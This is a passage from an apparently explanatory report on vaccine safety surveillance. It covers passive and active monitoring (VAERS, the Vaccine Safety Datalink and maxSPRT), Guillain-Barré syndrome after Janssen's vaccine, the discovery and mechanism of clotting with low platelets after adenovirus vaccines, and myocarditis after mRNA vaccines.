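The ratio depends somewhat on the background rate, which may have changed during the pandemic. But to account for all 123 cases, the background rate would have to be 8.4 per 100,000 a year, more than four times the top of the usual range. Verifying the diagnoses lowered the ratio, though it stayed well above 1. The ratio was higher for the 21-day window because the cases clustered in the first three weeks, and a longer window includes more background cases.

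Publicity is harder to rule out. In April, CDC and FDA had paused the vaccine because of rare blood clots, and the news may have made doctors more suspicious of any illness that followed vaccination. FDA's public warning about GBS on 12 July can't have inflated the count in its first calculation, which used reports received before that date.

Reports from the mRNA vaccines strengthen the case. Verified reports of GBS within 21 days of vaccination were 0.33 times the expected number for Pfizer's vaccine and 0.41 times for Moderna's. If those vaccines neither cause nor prevent GBS, then VAERS captured only a third to two-fifths of the cases that occurred by chance. If it captured a similar share after Janssen's vaccine, the true ratio of observed to expected cases was closer to 10 than to 3.8.

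Under-reporting also means that a ratio below 1 in VAERS isn't very reassuring. At the same level of reporting, a vaccine that doubled the risk of GBS would produce a ratio of only about 0.7 or 0.8.

### Searching health records every week

In *active surveillance*, researchers search the health records of a defined population for chosen conditions instead of relying on anyone to send in a report. The main US system for vaccines is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC and several health care organisations started in 1990. It links each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses, so researchers know how many people were vaccinated, how many weren't and who fell ill in each group.

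*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how the Datalink began to check its data weekly. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine for infants, became available in the United States in late 1998. By July 1999, VAERS reports suggested that it caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction, and later studies found more than 20 times the usual risk in the 3 to 14 days after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine before it was withdrawn. When researchers replayed the Datalink's old records as if they had arrived week by week, the weekly checks detected the problem fairly easily.

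The weekly checks became routine in 2005. They soon showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately, and US advisers changed their recommendation. The checks can also ease concern about a suspected side effect. When VAERS received several reports of GBS after a new meningitis vaccine, the Datalink showed no increase, and vaccination continued while researchers gathered more data.

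For the COVID-19 vaccines, researchers monitored Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS) and 22 other serious conditions each week. *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink* (Hanson, Goddard and colleagues, 2022) used records for about 10.2 million people aged 12 or over. A computer search found 22 people with a new diagnostic code for GBS after Janssen's vaccine, and reviewers confirmed 11 of these cases. Across all the vaccines, reviewers most often rejected a case because the patient had a history of GBS and no new symptoms.

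A weekly check of a fixed list can also miss conditions that aren't on it. The National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025) includes a later Datalink study that used tree-based data mining, which scans a branching list of diagnoses for unexpected clusters.

### Why repeated tests need a stricter threshold

A single test of a harmless vaccine at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance is much higher if researchers test the growing data every week and stop at the first significant result, because a random run of cases in any week can cause a false alarm. For a standard two-sided test at equally spaced intervals, the chance is about 14% after five tests and 37% after a hundred.

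The Datalink's researchers first used an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares the hypothesis of no added risk with one particular increase. They got contradictory answers about the same vaccine, depending on which increase they chose. For example, if a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase will tend to detect it, but a test for a doubling will tend to indicate no increase, because the data are closer to no effect than to a doubling.

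The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or maxSPRT. Each week, researchers compare the observed number of cases, *c*, with the number expected from a harmless vaccine, *m*. If *c* is larger than *m*, they find the increase in risk that fits the data best, which is simply *c* ÷ *m*. They then calculate how much more probable the data are with that increase than without it. Using the Poisson distribution, the logarithm of that ratio is

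*c* × ln(*c* ÷ *m*) − (*c* − *m*)

The researchers raise an alarm if this number crosses a threshold that a harmless vaccine would have only a 5% chance of crossing at any time in the planned period. For surveillance planned to run until ten cases are expected, the threshold is about 3.5. If two cases are expected so far, six observed cases give 2.6, which isn't enough to raise an alarm, and seven give 3.8, which is. Six cases would have been significant in a single one-sided test (P = 0.017), but checking the data every week requires a stricter threshold.

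Researchers elsewhere have used the same method. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes monthly maxSPRT checks on 15 conditions in US children, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* also describes monthly tests. The US study describes its comparison with past rates as a rapid screening method because it has only limited control for other differences between the groups.

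For GBS after COVID-19 vaccines, Hanson and colleagues instead used a regression model with a fixed threshold of P < 0.0048, which kept the total chance of a false alarm below 5% over two years of weekly tests. Dividing 5% by 104 weeks would give a threshold about ten times as strict, which would be too cautious because each week's data consist mostly of the previous week's. Even with the correction, researchers who monitor 23 conditions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm per vaccine.

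On each calendar day, their main analysis compared people vaccinated in the previous 21 days with similar people who had received the same vaccine 22 to 42 days earlier. This design avoids comparing vaccinated people with the unvaccinated, who may differ in many ways. But it never raised an alarm about Janssen's vaccine. The estimated risk was 6 times as high in the first 21 days as in the comparison period, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 148. Over a 42-day window, the one-sided P value was 0.03, which would be significant in an ordinary test but did not meet the stricter threshold used here.

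The Datalink recorded only 483,053 Janssen doses, nearly two-thirds of them given within seven weeks. This left few people in the later comparison period while others were in the early one. When Hanson and colleagues compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people instead, the risk was 10.6 times as high in the vaccinated, with an interval of 5.2 to 20.2. They gave this result more weight because it was much more precise, but warned that the unvaccinated might differ in unmeasured ways and that nobody had reviewed their records.

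Despite its faults, VAERS gave the clearer early warning of this harm because it covered the whole country. The Datalink then provided evidence that didn't depend on who chose to file a report.

### Controlled studies

*Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends doing a more careful study after an alarm, because early checks usually have too little data to adjust well for other differences between groups. But according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, two-thirds of the 18 studies it reviewed reported only signal detection, with no rigorous follow-up.

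A *self-controlled case series* includes only people who had the illness, and asks when they had it. Suppose that 100 people develop GBS during 280 days of observation, and that each has a 28-day risk window after vaccination. If the vaccine is harmless and the risk is otherwise constant, about 10 cases should fall in that window. If 18 do, the rate ratio is

(18 ÷ 28) ÷ (82 ÷ 252) ≈ 2.0

Each person serves as their own control, so sex, genes and long-standing illnesses can't explain the result. Researchers still have to adjust for influences that change over time, such as a wave of infections during the vaccination campaign. People who have just had GBS may also put off vaccination, which leaves too few cases in the weeks before vaccination and makes the vaccine look more dangerous than it is. Researchers commonly correct for this by treating those weeks separately.

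An English study, *Neurological complications after first dose of COVID-19 vaccines and SARS-CoV-2 infection*, applied this method to hospital admissions and deaths. The rate of GBS was about twice as high in the 28 days after AstraZeneca's vaccine (rate ratio 2.04, interval 1.60 to 2.60), with no clear increase after Pfizer's (0.86, interval 0.54 to 1.36). The rate was 5.25 times as high in the 28 days after a positive coronavirus test and 33 times as high on the day of the test. The test-day figure is probably so high in part because hospitals were testing patients on admission, a bias that self-control doesn't remove.

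A *registry cohort* compares the rate of illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, using national records of vaccinations, hospital diagnoses and deaths. The Nordic countries have these records for almost everyone who lives there, and used them to study heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines. Since the records include people who stayed well, researchers can calculate how many extra people fall ill as well as the relative increase in risk. Researchers also avoid the biases of voluntary reporting, and can adjust for recorded differences such as age and medical history.

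Researchers can't adjust for differences between the groups that nobody recorded. People who are very ill are less likely to get vaccinated, so vaccinated people can appear healthier for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. *Rare Adverse Events Associated with BNT162b2 mRNA Vaccine (Pfizer-BioNTech)* (Yong, Halim and colleagues, 2022) describes a US study in which people who received Pfizer's vaccine had about 60% fewer deaths from causes other than COVID-19. A British study found that they also had fewer leg fractures, which a COVID-19 vaccine presumably doesn't prevent. Researchers use such unrelated outcomes, called *negative controls*, to check for hidden differences between the groups.

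Comparing two vaccines reduces this problem, because everyone in the study chose to be vaccinated. Hanson and colleagues found that GBS was 20.6 times as common in the three weeks after Janssen's vaccine as after an mRNA vaccine, an excess of 15.5 cases per million recipients. The confidence interval for the ratio was wide, from 6.9 to 64.7, because the comparison relied on nine cases after Janssen's vaccine and eight after mRNA vaccines.

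The size of the risk is still uncertain. Counting only cases at levels 1 to 3, the Datalink recorded 16.6 cases within 21 days per million Janssen doses, and VAERS recorded 3.3. VAERS seems to have captured about a fifth of the cases, but the Datalink had so few that the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly half.

### How quickly a harm can show up

The number of reports that researchers can expect by a given date is

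expected reports = doses given × rate of the harm per dose × share reported

If a vaccine harms 1 recipient in 100,000 and doctors report half the cases, two million doses will produce about 10 reports. The reports will arrive gradually, because people take time to fall ill and doctors take time to report. The median time from receiving Janssen's vaccine to the first symptoms of GBS was 13 days.

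Whether 10 reports are alarming depends on how many there would be anyway. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, counted 54 confirmed cases of blood clots with low platelets (TTS) after 14.1 million doses, or 3.8 per million. This rate counts only reported cases, so a million doses would produce about four reports. Doctors see this combination so rarely that even four reports would stand out, whereas four extra heart attacks would not, because heart attacks are common.

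The next table shows roughly how many doses it takes for the average result to cross a maxSPRT threshold of 3.5. The calculation assumes that the vaccine harms 1 recipient in 100,000 within 42 days, and that doctors report half of all cases, whether or not the vaccine caused them.

| Background rate of the illness | Doses needed | Total reports by then | Reports expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
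| 1 in 100,000 a year | 460,000 | about 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 2 million | 22 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 17 million | 1,035 | 950 |

The vaccine harms the same proportion of people in every row, but the most common illness takes about 36 times as many doses to detect as the rarest. The difference is likely to be larger in practice, because doctors are more likely to report a strange illness than a familiar one, and researchers rarely know the exact share of cases reported. In the last row, if doctors reported 46% of cases and researchers assumed 50%, the researchers would see no excess.

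## Blood clots with low platelets after adenovirus-vector vaccines

One volunteer in Janssen's trial, a healthy 25-year-old man, developed thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), a combination of blood clots and low platelets. The experts who reviewed his case in 2020 concluded that the vaccine had not caused it. Within months, doctors in Europe were seeing TTS in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. In 2026, researchers identified the viral protein responsible for it.

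### The case in Janssen's trial

The European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on Embolic and Thrombotic events* (2021) describes the case day by day. The man had his injection in September 2020 and felt feverish and achy for a few days, as many recipients did. On day 9 he fell ill again, with fever, headache and abdominal pain, and tested negative for the coronavirus. Most of these symptoms passed, but the headache never quite went away. On day 19 he had trouble seeing, passed out and had a seizure.

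Doctors found bleeding in his brain and a clot in one of the large veins that drain it. His platelet count was 64,000 per microlitre, below the normal minimum of about 150,000. The radiologist who removed the clot saw the blood clotting again, and the next day a new clot blocked the same vein. After a second operation the man improved, and he went home a week after his seizure.

Janssen paused the trial in October and consulted specialists in blood disorders, neurology and infectious disease. They blamed a combination of the man's unusually narrow brain vein and an apparent tendency for his blood to clot, which an unidentified infection around day 9 had probably made worse. The hospital thought naproxen, a painkiller he had taken, might explain the low platelets. The investigator and the company judged the vaccine unrelated, and the trial resumed.

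The United States later recorded 3.8 cases per million doses. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the 21,895 vaccinated people in the trial was about 0.08, and eleven out of twelve trials of this size would have had none. Under-reporting means the true rate is probably higher, but the trial was still unlikely to contain even one case.

Nobody could have interpreted the case correctly at the time, because the syndrome was still unknown. By March 2021 someone in the placebo group had also developed a brain-vein clot, so comparing the two groups showed no excess. Researchers couldn't search for a pattern in platelet counts either, because Janssen had measured them routinely only in its first small studies. When the company searched its safety database in late March, it found 132 reports involving clots, bleeding or low blood-cell counts, but only 15 of them mentioned platelets.

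A blood test for antibodies against platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release, would also have helped, but his doctors had little reason to order it. Hospitals use this test when a patient reacts badly to the blood thinner heparin, and this man's platelets were low before he received any. A later test found the antibodies, according to the NHS's *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after Ad26.COV2.S Vaccination*, which summarises a letter from Janssen. The supposed infection on day 9 may therefore have been the start of the syndrome.

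The case would have been striking to someone already looking for this exact combination. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a study of Finland's national registers, estimated that a brain-vein clot with low platelets normally affects 0.18 people per million in any four weeks. At that rate, the chance of seeing a case among 21,895 people in four weeks is about 1 in 250. But the Finnish estimate only came out in 2021, and some unlikely events happen by chance in any large trial.

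The trial's early excess of clots among vaccinated people suggested a problem, but a different one from clots with low platelets. By mid-March 2021, 21 vaccinated people and 9 on placebo had had clots in veins, while 8 vaccinated people and 14 on placebo had had clots in arteries. The European Medicines Agency listed vein clots as an important potential risk. Most of the vein clots were ordinary ones in the legs or lungs, and a doctor watching for them would not have known to check for low platelets.

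Janssen was slow to recognise the case in its own trial, even after regulators asked about it. On 29 March, the company told the agency that nobody in the trial had developed clots together with low platelets. The agency's reviewers pointed out that the company's description of the young man's illness included both.

### How doctors in Europe recognised the syndrome

The first reports of these clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine came from Austria and Denmark. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and the Bridge between First and Fourth Dose*, a review, describes the first patient in a series from Germany and Austria, a healthy 49-year-old health worker vaccinated in mid-February 2021. Five days later she developed chills, fever, nausea and stomach pain. She reached a hospital on day 10, where a scan showed a clot in a vein in her abdomen. She died the next day, and the autopsy also found a clot in a brain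 vein. By 15 March the doctors had details of ten more patients, whose clots had begun 5 to 16 days after the injection.

The European Medicines Agency confirmed a safety signal for AstraZeneca's vaccine on 12 March. The signal first covered clots of all kinds, but reviewers soon narrowed it to clots in unusual places together with low platelets.

Andreas Greinacher, a German specialist in transfusion medicine, and his colleagues noticed that the patients resembled people with heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. In that illness, heparin binds to PF4, and the immune system makes antibodies against the two together. The antibodies activate platelets, which clump into clots, and this uses up platelets and lowers their count. The vaccinated patients had not received heparin before they fell ill, but all 28 whose blood the team tested had the antibodies, according to the review *Coagulopathies after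 Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 May Be Derived from a Combined Effect*. Their blood activated platelets in the laboratory when the researchers added PF4, with or without heparin.

Tanzi, in *Rapid response required for COVID-19 vaccine-associated thrombocytopenia*, counts 39 patients in three independent series that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in early April. Doctors now call the illness vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis (VITT) when they find antibodies against PF4 and no better explanation. The antibody test let doctors judge a single case with some confidence, but it needs careful use because about 5% of healthy people have some antibodies against PF4 that do not activate platelets.

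The case counts supported the same conclusion. The Finnish study found two people with a brain-vein clot and low platelets among 200,397 recipients of AstraZeneca's vaccine, when 0.04 cases would be expected at the normal rate. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand such studies would find two or more cases.

On 7 April the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's product information should list the syndrome as a very rare side effect. The same day, Britain's regulator, the MHRA, said the evidence of a link had grown stronger, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 have a different vaccine where possible. Several other European countries restricted the adenovirus vaccines to older people, because most of the early patients were women under 60.

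Some of this early pattern reflected who was getting vaccinated. *Understanding thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* (Buoninfante, Andeweg and colleagues, 2022) reports on a workshop where specialists concluded that the initial excess of women among British cases matched the makeup of the group vaccinated first. In a later British series of 220 patients with definite or probable VITT, 55% were female, the median age was 48, and 22% died. Those cases followed 24 million first doses, a rate of about 9 per million.

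### The American pause

By early April the European agency also knew of three cases after Janssen's vaccine, in the young man from the trial and two American women. It learned of a fourth on 8 April. The next day its safety committee decided the evidence was still too weak to change the product information and asked the company for more data.

American regulators acted more abruptly, and on 13 April the FDA and CDC recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. NeurologyLive's *Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine Paused After Reports of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis* (2021) reported that six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in veins of the brain 6 to 16 days after the injection, and one had died. About 6.8 million Americans had received the vaccine by then.

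Janssen did not accept that its vaccine was responsible. In the company's letter of 16 April, Sadoff, Davis and Douoguih (2021) argued that the number of cases was within the normal range for brain-vein clots, which they put at 0.2 to 1.57 per 100,000 people a year. If each of the 6.8 million recipients is counted for three weeks, those rates give 0.8 to 6.1 expected cases, so six reports would be just within the range. But those rates include all brain-vein clots, most of which occur with normal platelets. In the Finnish registers, only 18 of 117 confirmed cases had low platelets.

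The result is very different when the comparison of observed to expected cases counts only clots with low platelets. At the Finnish rate, 8 million recipients would have had at most 1.4 such cases in four weeks. American doctors had reported 12 by 21 April. EAN's *US Case Reports of Cerebral Venous Sinus Thrombosis With Thrombocytopenia* notes that three of these patients had died and three were still in intensive care.

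The letter also argued that the two adenovirus vaccines might have quite different effects, because their vectors attach to different molecules on human cells and the vaccines carry different versions of the spike protein. These differences are real, but they turned out not to matter because the protein responsible is inside both viruses.

During the pause, CDC's vaccine advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, held two emergency meetings. Confirmed cases rose to 15, all in women. NEJM (2021) put the rate at about 1 in 500,000 recipients overall and 1 in 140,000 among women aged 18 to 49. Vaccines were still scarce, and the advisers judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. The pause ended on 23 April with a new warning, mainly for women under 50.

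Janssen estimated that more than 100,000 Americans a day had been receiving the vaccine just before the pause. Ten days at that pace would have meant about a million doses and, at the rate recorded later, about four cases. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors, who would normally treat a clot with heparin. The World Health Organization now advises using other blood thinners instead where they are available, along with immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood). It reserves platelet transfusions for emergencies such as active bleeding.

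### Rates and deaths in the United States

Oliver and colleagues broke down the 54 American cases among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021 by age and sex.

| Group | Doses (millions) | Cases | Cases per million doses | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–29 | 1.09 | 5 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Women 30–39 | 1.04 | 11 | 10.6 | 2 |
| Women 40–49 | 1.11 | 10 | 9.0 | 2 |
| Women 50–64 | 2.00 | 9 | 4.5 | 2 |
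| Women 65 and over | 1.10 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Men 18–29 | 1.57 | 3 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Men 30–39 | 1.44 | 3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Men 40–49 | 1.39 | 6 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Men 50–64 | 2.34 | 5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Men 65 and over | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 14.08 | 54 | 3.8 | 8 |

The rate was highest among women in their thirties, but that estimate is based on only 11 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 per million. Across all ages, the rate was 5.8 per million in women and 2.2 per million in men. After April the syndrome no longer appeared limited to young women, since 17 of the 54 patients were men.

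The death rate among people who developed the syndrome did not fall after the warnings. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died (13%), compared with three of the 15 vaccinated after it (20%). With only eight deaths, a rise at least this large would occur by chance about four times in ten, so the figures don't show that the illness became deadlier, and they don't rule out some improvement in treatment. Oliver and colleagues suggest that the worst brain-vein clots progress too quickly for better-informed doctors to make much difference. All eight patients who died already had signs of a poor outlook, such as bleeding or swelling in the brain, when they arrived at the hospital.

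*Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports 60 cases and 9 deaths among more than 17 million people by June 2022. None of the cases followed a second dose, although about 1.5 million second doses had been given. At the first-dose rate, about five cases would have been expected, and the chance of seeing none was about 1 in 200. A second dose therefore seems safer than a first, possibly because the people most likely to react had already done so after their first dose and did not get a second.

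### Why national rates differed almost ninetyfold

*Responding to COVID-19 vaccine-related safety events* (Cho, Amarasinghe and Takashima, 2023) gives reporting rates for the syndrome up to the end of August 2021, ranging from 0.2 per million doses in Asian countries to 17.6 in Nordic countries. Much of the difference probably comes from diagnosis and reporting. A case enters the statistics only if the patient gets to a hospital with a scanner, someone measures the platelets, a doctor has heard of the syndrome, and the doctor files a report. If only a third of cases got through each of these four steps, the reporting rate would be about one-eightieth of the true rate, which is nearly enough to explain the 88-fold difference.

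Death rates give some support to this explanation. In low- and middle-income countries, 31.6% of reported patients died, compared with 15% in the United States. Doctors with few tests would tend to recognise only the most severe cases, which would raise the death rate among reported patients. Poorer treatment would also raise it, so the difference isn't conclusive.

South Africa gave the same vaccine to a closely watched group and to the general public, which allows a rough check. Jacobson, Schapkaitz and colleagues (2023), in *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers*, followed 477,234 health workers after Janssen's vaccine, phoning participants and doctors to check reports. They found two cases, about 4 per million, which is close to the American rate. Nationally, doctors had reported only two mild cases after more than 9.5 million doses, about 0.2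 per million. Missed cases are the most likely reason for the difference, but the evidence is thin because one of the two health workers had nearly normal platelets and no PF4 antibodies.

That study was 22 times as large as the vaccine group in Janssen's trial, but it still couldn't measure the risk. Brain-vein clots with low platelets were 10.6 times as common as expected, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 58.8, and the researchers drew no conclusion from the comparison.

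Countries also gave the vaccines to different people. In the American figures, women in their thirties had six times the rate of women over 65, so a country that started with young nurses would see more cases than one that started with pensioners. Definitions of the disease also varied, and hospital records had no code for it because it had been identified only months earlier. The experts at the European workshop could not rule out inherited differences between populations.

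For the same reasons, nobody can say with confidence which of the two vaccines was riskier. Buoninfante and colleagues give ranges of 3.2 to 16.1 cases per million doses for AstraZeneca's and 1.7 to 3.7 for Janssen's, but the two vaccines went to different countries, which had different ways of finding cases.

### Comparing the vaccines directly

Li, Burn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events*, tried to avoid these problems by comparing adenovirus vaccines with mRNA vaccines within the same health databases. They matched recipients on age, past illnesses, medicines and other recorded characteristics, and counted diagnoses in the 28 days after vaccination. They also checked for bias using 92 negative controls, which are conditions not expected to be related to vaccination. In some of the comparisons for Janssen's vaccine,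 more than a fifth of these conditions appeared to be linked to vaccination, usually with a higher risk, so the researchers adjusted their results for this bias.

Low platelets, with or without a clot, were 1.33 times as common after a first dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine as after Pfizer's (interval 1.18 to 1.50), or about 9 more people per 100,000 in four weeks. Vein clots with low platelets were 2.26 times as common after Janssen's vaccine as after Pfizer's, but the interval, 0.93 to 5.52, just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

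These ratios look modest for a syndrome that hardly ever occurs without an adenovirus vaccine. The main reason is that the databases had no PF4 tests, so Li and colleagues had to count anyone with a clot and low platelets within ten days of each other. Illnesses such as cancer can produce both, and patients with these illnesses appear in both vaccine groups and pull the ratio towards 1. Studies in the Nordic countries, where records are more complete, found 1.6 to 2.5 brain-vein clots per 100,000 doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and found no such pattern after the mRNA vaccines.

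By late 2021 the United States had plenty of mRNA vaccine, so people could get that instead of Janssen's. For every million women aged 18 to 49, the government's analysts estimated that Janssen's vaccine would prevent 3,729 hospital admissions for COVID-19 over 180 days, and that 8 women would develop TTS and 5 Guillain-Barré syndrome. They estimated that an mRNA vaccine would prevent 4,700 admissions and that 2 women would develop heart inflammation. On 16 December the advisory committee voted 15 to 0 to prefer the mRNA vaccines for all adults, though it still considered Janssen's vaccine better than none.

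The FDA revoked the authorisation of Janssen's vaccine in June 2023. Rey, in *A Case of Misdirected Immunity*, attributes this to the clotting risk, but Janssen had requested the revocation after its American stock expired. AstraZeneca gave up its European licence in May 2024, citing a surplus of newer vaccines. The clots had damaged demand for both products, but no regulator found that either vaccine did more harm than good overall.

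### What causes the clots

For several years there were two main theories. AstraZeneca and some academic groups thought that PF4 stuck to the outer shell of the adenovirus, and that the immune system then attacked both. Janssen could not reproduce this binding with its own vector, and suspected the spike protein combined with inflammation and some predisposition in the patient. Eleven people who had recovered from VITT later caught COVID-19, which exposed them to a great deal of spike protein. Their PF4 antibodies did not rise significantly, which was a serious problem for the spike theory.

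Flinders University's *Scientific sleuthing solves vaccine side-effect* recounts a series of findings that then pointed to the adenovirus itself. In 2022 an Australian team found that the PF4 antibodies of different patients were almost identical and came from the same inherited gene. In 2023 the Canadian researcher Ted Warkentin described virtually the same illness in people who had caught an ordinary adenovirus cold and had not recently been vaccinated. A year later, the research groups showed that antibodies from the vaccinated patients and the infected patients were indistinguishable.

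In *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026) identified what triggers the illness. In their account, it develops as follows.

1. The vaccine exposes the immune system to protein VII, which lies in the core of the adenovirus with its DNA. The protein has a strong positive electric charge, and so does PF4.
2. Some people make antibodies against protein VII. An antibody consists of heavy and light chains, and the genes for the light chains differ slightly from person to person. Everyone who develops VITT has one of two versions (numbered 02 and 03) of a light-chain gene called IGLV3-21.
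3. As antibody-producing cells multiply, they mutate their antibody genes at random, which normally helps the body find antibodies that bind better. In a very few people, one of these mutations, K31E, replaces the amino acid lysine at position 31 of the light chain with glutamate. Lysine has a positive charge and glutamate a negative one.
4. The altered antibody now binds to positively charged PF4. Each antibody can hold two PF4 molecules, so they build up into large clusters.
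5. The clusters activate platelets. The platelets form clots throughout the body, and their number in the blood falls because the clots consume them faster than the body can replace them.

The evidence for this is unusually direct. Wang and colleagues worked out the amino acid sequences of PF4 antibodies from 21 patients and read the light-chain genes of 100. They then extracted antibodies from patients' blood according to which part of the virus they stuck to. The harmful PF4 antibodies appeared only among those that stuck to protein VII. They were absent from those that stuck to the intact virus, which counts against the idea that its outer shell is the trigger.

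In the most convincing experiment, the researchers reversed the mutation in a harmful antibody by changing position 31 back to lysine. The antibody stopped causing clots in the laboratory and in mice, and again bound preferentially to protein VII. Rey adds that in healthy vaccinated people, antibodies against protein VII do not bind PF4.

This also explains why the syndrome is so rare even though the gene versions are common. In someone with the right gene, an antibody cell must still acquire one particular mutation and then multiply. The same mechanism may explain why the illness develops so quickly. PF4 antibodies can appear five days after the injection, which is too soon for a first response to a foreign protein. Many patients had probably had adenovirus colds before, so they may already have had cells that recognised protein VII.

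The mechanism doesn't explain why women in their thirties and forties had the highest rates in the United States. Inherited differences could explain part of the almost ninetyfold gap between countries, but genes alone could explain all of it only if the two gene versions were almost ninety times as common in one population as in the other.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Before 2021, doctors knew that PF4 antibodies could cause clots, and they had seen rare cases without heparin, some after infections. But nobody had connected these clots with adenoviruses. Ordinary animal tests would have been little help, since the illness depends on a human antibody gene and a chance mutation. Researchers studied the clots in mice engineered to carry human PF4 and the human receptor through which the antibodies activate platelets.

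Earlier vaccines made with Janssen's vector had not revealed the side effect either. By the end of March 2021, more than 200,000 people had received one, mainly against Ebola. At a rate of 3.8 cases per million, we would expect about 0.8 cases in that group, so the chance of at least one was only slightly better than even. Many of these people lived in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, where a doctor might well have lacked the tests to recognise a case.

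Genetic screening would not be practical even now. If half of all people carry one of the two gene versions, the rate among carriers would be about 7.6 per million, and a clinic would have to turn away roughly 130,000 carriers to prevent one case.

Changing the vaccine is more promising. Flinders University says developers could modify or remove protein VII to eliminate the risk, and Rey suggests replacing it with another viral protein that doesn't provoke such antibodies. This is worth trying because adenovirus vaccines are cheap and easier to distribute than mRNA vaccines, which matters most in poorer countries. But a redesigned virus would still have to grow in the factory and deliver its gene, and a replacement protein might cause other problems.

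Laboratory tests could show fairly quickly whether the new vector still provokes the dangerous type of antibody, but showing that the clots have become rarer in people would take far longer. By the rule of three, about 790,000 people would have to receive the new vaccine without a case before researchers could be confident that the rate was below 3.8 per million.

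## Heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines

TTS was so unusual that a handful of cases alarmed doctors. Myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, is a familiar illness that often follows a viral infection. Before the pandemic, American hospitals admitted about 9 in 100,000 men aged 18 to 24 with it each year. In any given week, a man in that age group was roughly 40 times as likely to develop myocarditis as a Finn was to develop a brain-vein clot with low platelets.

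Myocarditis also has no equivalent of the PF4 antibody test. Doctors can measure troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from injured heart muscle, but it rises whatever caused the injury. A young man with chest pain and high troponin three days after vaccination may have myocarditis caused by a virus. Researchers therefore had to show that vaccinated people developed myocarditis more often than usual.

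CDC and FDA monitored for myocarditis from the start of COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors had already found, in American military personnel, that the smallpox vaccine can cause it.

### Discovery in spring 2021

The main Pfizer and Moderna trials reported no myocarditis. According to the review *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*, the first reports came from Israel in April 2021, about four months after the United States authorised the two vaccines. An early series described six men with a median age of 23, five of whom fell ill after their second dose. *COVID-19 Vaccines and Myocarditis* recounts that American military doctors then reported myocarditis in 23 men with a median age of 25. Sixteen had received Moderna's vaccine and seven Pfizer's. None had a history of heart disease, and four had hearts that were pumping less strongly than they should.

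Reports of myocarditis to VAERS rose steeply. *Myocarditis and Other Cardiovascular Complications of the mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines* found 103 reports labelled as myocarditis among the 127,496 of all kinds from December 2020 to May 2021. By 11 June, CDC had counted 1,226, according to the case report *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis*. Americans had received about 296 million mRNA doses by then, 52 million of them given to people aged 12 to 29.

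Publicity probably explains some of the increase, since the news had begun to cover the Israeli cases in late April. But the vaccines had also only recently reached the people most at risk. Countries vaccinated older people first, and the vaccines cause little or no detectable myocarditis in that group. Among men aged 18 to 24, there were 52 reported cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine, compared with fewer than one per million among men aged 50 to 64.

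On 23 June, CDC's advisers reviewed the benefits and risks for young people. Two days later, FDA added a warning about myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) to the fact sheets for both vaccines.

### The American reports

*Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) presents the largest series of individually checked cases. It covers 1,991 reports of myocarditis among 192 million people vaccinated by the end of August 2021. CDC's definition of a probable case required new symptoms, abnormal heart tests and no other identifiable cause. A confirmed case also needed a tissue sample or a heart MRI that showed inflammation. Reviewers accepted 1,626 reports, rejected 208 and lacked the information to judge 157.

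Males made up 82% of the cases, and the median age was 21. The table shows how many cases per million doses began within seven days of a second dose. The expected figures come from insurance claims for hospital stays from 2017 to 2019.

| Age | Males, Pfizer | Males, Moderna | Males, expected | Females, Pfizer | Females, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 70.7 | not authorised | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
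| 16–17 | 105.9 | not authorised | 1.3 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| 18–24 | 52.4 | 56.3 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 25–29 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
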